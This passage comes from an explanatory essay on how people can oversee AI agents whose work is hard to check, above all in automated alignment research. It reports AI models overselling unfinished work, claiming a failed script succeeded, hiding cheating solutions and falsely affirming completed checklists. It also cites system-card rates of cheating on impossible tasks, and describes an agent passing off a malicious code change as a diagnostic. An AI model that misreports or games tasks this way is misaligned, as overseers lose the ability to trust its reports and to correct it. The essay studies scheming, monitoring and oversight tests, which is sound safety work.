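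These assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The assistants made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A second opinion did not always help. During the attack, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The first assistant to review the proposal did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second assistant then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. Both assistants seem to have adopted the attackers' point of view, as one would expect if copies share a bias.

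The investigators found no specific evidence that the assistants misled them on purpose, but they were not confident they would have detected it. It is therefore unclear whether the poor account of the malicious change came from withheld knowledge or an unrecognised error. The invented differences look more like unrecognised errors, though the investigators do not report testing whether the assistant knew they were false.

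They think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also say they could not have investigated the incident in the time available without AI help. Replaying the assistants might have caught the missing data, but probably not a bias that every run shared.

The usual ways of recording incidents would also miss much of this. METR (2026) rates incidents involving AI agents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and one for what it did to avoid detection. An assistant that misreads a transcript in good faith would score nothing on either scale, even if its error changed the conclusion of an investigation.

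### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, had described similar trouble in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long research and programming tasks with little supervision. He found that they oversold their work, left parts undone and failed to mention problems, especially when the work was hard to check. The table gives four of his examples, sorted by the kind of failure they most resemble.

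| What the model did | What it said when asked | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Added new functions to a program but left the program using the old ones, and played this down in its report | It had not made the change | Shirking, perhaps with some lack of skill |
| Ran a set-up script that failed, and reported that the job was done | It knew that the script had failed | Withheld knowledge |
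| Combined several solutions, one of which cheated, without a clear warning | It immediately identified the cheating | Withheld knowledge |
| Wrote test questions that gave away part of the answer, and presented a neat sample | It immediately identified the flaw | Withheld knowledge, or an error it noticed only when asked |

A plain question was enough in each case. Greenblatt could ask whether there were any issues with the test questions without knowing what was wrong with them. When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. This is good news for the encryption firm in case B, whose agent doubts the lemma and keeps quiet, because anyone can ask an agent whether it has doubts.

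What the models knew beforehand is less clear. The question may prompt a model to look for a flaw it had not noticed, in which case the original failure was carelessness, not concealment. To help tell the two apart, an overseer could return to the moment before the report, leave the work unchanged and ask for a list of problems instead of a summary. If the model listed the flaw in every run, it was at least able to report it. But the new request might have prompted the model to look for the flaw, so the overseer would also need to check its earlier reasoning for signs that it had already noticed the flaw.

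Instructions alone often failed. Greenblatt told the models to complete a checklist before stopping, and set up the software so that they could stop only after stating that they had completed it. Sometimes a model made the statement without completing the checklist. An overseer can catch this kind of hidden action by comparing the statement with the log, if the log is reliable and the checklist steps are easy to recognise in it.

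Greenblatt also had fresh instances of the model review the work. Their reviews were reasonably accurate in simple cases, but in harder ones a confident write-up sometimes convinced them that the first model had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Their ratings could also mislead, because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less. He estimates that he solved about 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of another by designing prompts and reviews for his particular tasks, but this required his own judgement, which a less expert overseer could not have supplied.

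His estimates come from one experienced user, whose tasks were unusually difficult and unlike most people's. Anthropic has since released newer models. He also says he is unsure whether some failures came from bad motives or lack of ability. On some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, but he does not know how widely that applies.

Developers publish more systematic figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Redwood Research, the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. The same card describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure. Greenblatt is cautious about such descriptions because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led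 him to expect better behaviour than he saw.

Impossible tasks make good tests of honesty, since any claim of success must be false. The overseer doesn't need to understand the work, but somebody must establish beforehand that the task is impossible. ExploitGym shows that this can be hard, because its designers included many impossible tasks by accident. The overseer can't just take the model's word for it either, because Greenblatt found that models often declared a task impossible when it was only difficult.

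Failures are hardest to classify when the work itself is hard to mark. On conceptual and written tasks, Greenblatt often has the impression that the models barely try. A weak argument could come from lack of effort, or it could be the best the model can do. For tasks similar to his own, he gave about a 70 per cent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on work where human experts often disagree.

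These cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Greenblatt noticed the failed script because the machines did not work, and he found other problems by asking the right question. If a model had sincerely believed a false conclusion and nothing had broken, he would probably have counted the job as a success. Neither his account nor the investigation of the Hugging Face attack includes an estimate of such errors, and a company's records of its own failures leave them out too, because they go unnoticed.

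## Researchers' arguments about handing hard-to-check work to AI

Some researchers want AI agents to take over much of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A wrong conclusion in this research could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. People debating the plan have therefore thought hard about whether an overseer's power over an AI agent can make up for not knowing the right answers. They have few experiments, so they rely mostly on argument.

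### Wrong conclusions without misconduct

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They imagine a developer that uses many instances of one agent to study the next, more capable one. This work produces an estimate of the chance that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

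Much of this work consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but in the hard ones human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment researchers face many of these hard tasks because they can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful one.

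Human scientists misjudge evidence too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake was tolerable because they could keep testing, but an AI developer might discover its mistake only after releasing a misaligned system.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents' errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. If an agent's papers contain 100 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they wouldn't, and training removes 95 of the noticeable ones, the papers are much better, but reviewers would miss 20 of the 25 errors that remain. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test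 for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model taking it.

Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The developer does not know that all ten rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers fails.

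They give no figures, but an example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the new agent is scheming. If the theory is right, each paper has a 90 per cent chance of a reassuring result when the agent is safe, and a 30 per cent chance when it is scheming. If the theory is wrong, the chance is 90 per cent in both cases. All ten results are reassuring.

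A developer who takes the theory for granted would multiply the odds against scheming by 3 for each paper. Ten papers multiply them by about 59,000, so the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. A developer who gives the theory a 90 per cent chance of being right would calculate how likely ten reassuring results are from a scheming agent, compared with a safe one:

(0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰)/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

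The chance of scheming is then about 9 per cent, and ten more papers based on the same theory would not change it. The calculation is similar to the one for the false lemma, where fifty approvals could not rule out a shared misconception. But here a copy that checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

The developer could trust AI-written research less and lose some speed, but this prevents overconfidence only if it discounts the papers in the right way. If it halved the weight of each paper, so that each multiplied the odds by 1.5, it would still put the chance of scheming at 1.7 per cent. To reach 9 per cent, it has to know what the papers have in common.

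Retraining on human approval can't fix errors that humans approve of, so a developer might train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over to the harder one. For example, to get agents that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, it could train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the agents will learn to predict misleading results. The developer also can't measure how well the skill carried over, because nobody can reliably score the experiments the agents design. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate and similar methods can solve this problem yet, since these methods don't properly combine uncertain judgements that depend on each other.

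This is the most direct argument that unrecognised errors would remain even with control over an agent, though its evidence from current systems is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attempts to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45 per cent of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. Both are misconduct on tasks that somebody knew were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues also mention convincing but false mathematical proofs, which are closer to the encryption firm's problem, but they do not estimate how often AI research contains errors that neither the agent nor the reviewer can see.

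### Whether an ignorant buyer can get good work

A buyer who knows too little may also ask for the wrong thing. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, recalls a comedy sketch in which a client demands seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some drawn in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client doesn't know enough geometry to understand why.

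Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to AI would be like a client who can't judge the work they are buying. Such a client may well hire somebody equally ignorant, or somebody willing to hide the problems. The developer of an AI agent chooses which behaviour to reward instead of whom to hire, but needs the same knowledge to choose well. A developer who can't tell that the work is bad can't improve it by trying again. Wentworth also considers more elaborate arrangements, such as having copies of a model work together or having one model criticise another's proposals, and argues that none of them makes up for the client's lack of knowledge.

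A reader, Jonathan Paulson, objected that this argument would rule out most white-collar work, since Apple makes iPhones even though nobody could design a whole one alone. Wentworth replied that delegation usually works because the buyer could have done each part, or because the product is fairly standard. Experts also monitor each other. Placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. A copy of an AI agent is a poor check on the original if it has the same misconceptions.

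Wentworth's uncle, who works in the septic business, hired somebody to write an app for keeping track of customers. He could tell the result was slow and full of bugs, but not which developer would have done better. With an AI agent, he could have ordered fifty versions and kept the fastest, but he still would not have known whether it stored his customers' details safely.

Another reader argued that a non-expert can buy almost anything if success is easy to recognise. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without knowing how to build a rocket. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because his era had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked. Wentworth broadly accepted this and advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial knowledge should help them recognise success.

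A disagreement about how hard checking is in general underlies these arguments. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, the view that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Wentworth warns that he is putting Christiano's view in his own terms. He writes that delegating alignment work to AI would make total sense to him if he shared that view.

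Wentworth argues against it using the objects in his own house. He believes that if he thoroughly researched one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He did not notice the flaw when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. A reader replied that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers good features he had not noticed, and that a buyer needs a refrigerator worth its price, not the best one possible.

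Both could be right about refrigerators, since most hidden flaws in household goods do their owners little harm. But one false lemma can make a 100-page security proof worthless. Checking work might be easier than doing it in most jobs and still fail in the few that matter most here. Christiano himself helped to document arguments whose flaws neither side of a debate could find.

Wentworth's argument applies to both kinds of hidden knowledge, because a client who can't judge the work has the same problem whether the expert is lying or mistaken. The argument is weaker when the expert is withholding knowledge, because an overseer without expertise can sometimes expose this by replaying an agent with different incentives.

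### Judging the worker instead of the work

People accept a lot of work they can't check, because they trust whoever did it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can look at the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews.

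Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent one like it. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove little. Similarly, an overseer who knew that an agent was trying to do good work could trust its proof more than an identical proof from an agent that might be hiding something.

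An overseer can test how well an AI system's skills and habits carry over to harder work. Suppose people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. Carlsmith suggests training a model on difficulty 1 and testing it on difficulty 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on difficulties 1 and 2 would do well on difficulty 3. An operator can repeat the experiment from the same starting weights with different training each time. Carlsmith accepts that the method fails if the model deliberately misleads people about how it will behave on harder problems.

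This method can give evidence of honest mistakes as well as withheld effort, but someone must know the answers to the problems of difficulty 2. The step from 2 to 3 must also resemble the step from 1 to 2. If problems of difficulty 2 only need longer calculations, while those of difficulty 3 need a new way of thinking about space and time, success on the first step is little evidence of success on the second.

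Carlsmith thinks some kinds of alignment research are harder to evaluate than others. Sometimes researchers only want to improve a number, such as a score for honesty. Other times they run experiments and test predictions, as in ordinary science. He is most worried about conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the question, as in philosophy. He proposes that AI agents first do a great deal of experimental research, including on how skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. People could then use the results to help automate the conceptual work.

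Early results support the first part of that plan. Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten common failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' methods improved scores on safety benchmarks without making the models less capable, and the best one outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit of the model's behaviour in multi-turn conversations. The audit makes it less likely that the agents had only found a way to raise benchmark scores. But the benchmarks and the audit both work only if somebody can recognise bad behaviour.

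Some people expect training on more and more checkable tasks to produce good judgement on tasks that are hard to check. They can point out that language models already write well, although good writing has no precise definition. Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is a fuzzy task that people can judge, so training had a reliable signal. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

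In 2025 Joshua Clymer proposed handing AI development over to agents once developers had good reason to trust them. His plan helped inspire the scenario in Bowkis and colleagues' paper. He considers an agent trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in real work in every way that matters for safety. Developers would check that the agents were as skilled as the best human experts and weren't merely behaving well for the tests. Agents that could be trusted with three months of work would then help create and test agents for six months of work, and so on. Clymer hopes that, because each step is small, the agents would notice and repair small faults before they grew, but he says he doesn't know whether they would.

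Clymer's proposal works better against withheld knowledge than against misconceptions. An agent with a misconception could behave the same way in tests and in real work, and so count as trustworthy while being wrong in both. Small steps don't help if every agent in the chain has inherited the misconception. Clymer argues that handing over only has to be as safe as leaving people in charge, since people also make mistakes. He would also judge agents by how sensibly they respond to new evidence, not by whether they agree with their developers. An agent that does this well might eventually correct the misconception if evidence against it turns up.

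### Tests that no employee could take

The most detailed proposals for testing AI agents by copying, resetting and replaying them come from Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026). He considers a future in which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of making later systems safe, including the big strategic decisions. For these proposals, he assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and with agents that behave differently because they know they are being tested. He therefore designs his tests mainly to find agents that are wrong or don't really try.

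| Test | Who has the answer | What must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on data up to an early date and give it questions that people have since answered | Later researchers | Skill on questions that history has settled must extend to open ones |
| Ask the agent to reproduce or improve on unpublished research | The people who did the research | Agreement with those people must indicate good judgement |
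| Retrain copies under weaker oversight and see how their behaviour changes | A more careful overseer | The trend must continue beyond the best oversight available |
| Give the agents a long trial project | Reviewers, after a lot of work | Good work in the trial must continue in longer and riskier projects |

An early training cutoff would improve the encryption firm's plan to test its agent with old proofs. A current model may have read about the errors in those proofs during training, but a model trained only on mathematics from before 2015 could not have read about errors discovered later. Mathematicians cannot be tested this way because they cannot deliberately forget ten years of mathematics.

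Suppose the firm gives copies of the model 100 lemmas that mathematicians have since disproved, and finds none that every copy approves. It could then be about 95 per cent confident that the copies would all approve fewer than 3 per cent of false lemmas of that kind. To improve the estimate much, the firm would need to test more lemmas, because running more copies on the same 100 would barely help.

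However, a model trained on older data has different weights from the agent that the firm wants to use and may have different misconceptions, so its results are evidence about the training method and only indirectly about the agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing an existing model on research that people completed after its training cutoff. This tests the actual model, but fewer completed projects are available for a recent model. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished project and comparing how well they and human researchers continue it.

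Greenblatt mentions two possible sources of unpublished research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study risks from advanced AI. Both have unpublished conceptual work that resembles the hardest tasks people might want to delegate. An agent cannot have memorised research it has never seen, but the people who did the research could be wrong. An agent that agreed with them might be right or might have made the same mistake, and one that scored low might have noticed an error in their work.

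The test with weaker oversight makes better use of retraining. Suppose a developer retrains three copies of an agent from the same weights. Reviewers spend ten minutes scoring each piece of work from the first copy, an hour on each piece from the second and a day on each piece from the third. A panel then spends a month examining work from all three. If the copy with ten-minute reviews makes many more errors than the copy with day-long reviews, the quality of the work depends on the quality of oversight. The developer should then expect trouble on tasks that reviewers can't check properly even in a month. An employer can't run this test on people, because one person can't start the same career three times under different managers.

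Greenblatt hopes to find training methods whose results hardly change as oversight gets weaker. With such a method, the panel in this example would give all three copies similar scores. But it would also do so if all three made errors that it could not see. The test can show how much more harm a ten-minute review does than a month-long one, but not what the month-long review misses.

Trial projects take advantage of AI agents' speed. Greenblatt suggests a trial lasting about a fifth as long as the agents would later work on their own. If they would later work for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work, which is longer than an employer could wait before deciding whether to keep a new employee.

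Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is checking the result. In some fields, people might need many months or even years to judge a project that would have taken them several years to do. Copying makes work easier to produce but not easier to review. If people can review no faster than they could have done the work themselves, they would need about four years to review one month's output. Greenblatt hopes AI help could shorten the review, but is unsure whether it could shorten it by a large factor in every important field. He adds that in philosophy and similar work, even much more effort may not produce a highly accurate answer to compare with.

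Employers have also known many people, so they can use a new colleague's first few weeks of work to predict a good deal about how that person will behave later. These tests don't remove that advantage. Overseers have much less experience of how AI agents vary, and developers may make agents differ from each other in ways that people never do. Greenblatt expects the tests to help developers improve their agents, but does not expect them to provide a high level of assurance.

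### Answers that arrive late

Greenblatt suggests testing AI agents on forecasting, because it requires some of the same judgement as strategy and overseers can eventually check the forecasts against what happened. He would prefer agents that have not been trained on forecasting, since such training might teach them habits that work only for forecasts.

The same approach could work for the cancer laboratory's five-year plan. A developer could take a model whose training data ends in 2015, describe pairs of research programmes that began that year, and ask it which programme in each pair would achieve more. This would test for honest mistakes as well as dishonesty, and the scorer would not need the expertise to write a plan. It is probably the best way to use control over an AI system to guard against unrecognised error.

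Speed matters here because a good plan can fail through bad luck. Suppose a good judge picks the more successful of two research programmes 60 per cent of the time. That judge would still be right five times or fewer in ten choices about 37 per cent of the time, so a short record is weak evidence of skill. In 100 choices, the judge would be right 50 times or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time. A human research director may make only a few such choices in a career, but an AI system could make 100 in a day, with a reset after each one so that no answer influenced the next.

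The method can use only programmes that somebody ran, so it provides no evidence about ideas that every laboratory rejected. A late answer may also not show which judgement was wrong. In another of Wentworth's examples, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, a worker may never find out whether their part caused the failure. The developer in Bowkis and colleagues' scenario could have the same problem with an assessment that rests on hundreds of papers.

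Also, none of the past questions are about controlling systems much more capable than people. Carlsmith hopes that many experiments by AI agents will show how far good performance extends beyond the questions people can score. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people would need either a theory good enough to predict this or a way to score the hard tasks, and they think both are unsolved problems.

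The encryption firm can publish its protocol, offer a large reward for a successful attack and wait a year before relying on it, which a developer of dangerous AI systems may not be able to do. A successful attack would show the firm that the protocol is insecure, without the firm having to understand page 60. If nobody succeeds, the firm has some evidence that the protocol is secure, and it comes from people who do not share the agent's blind spots.
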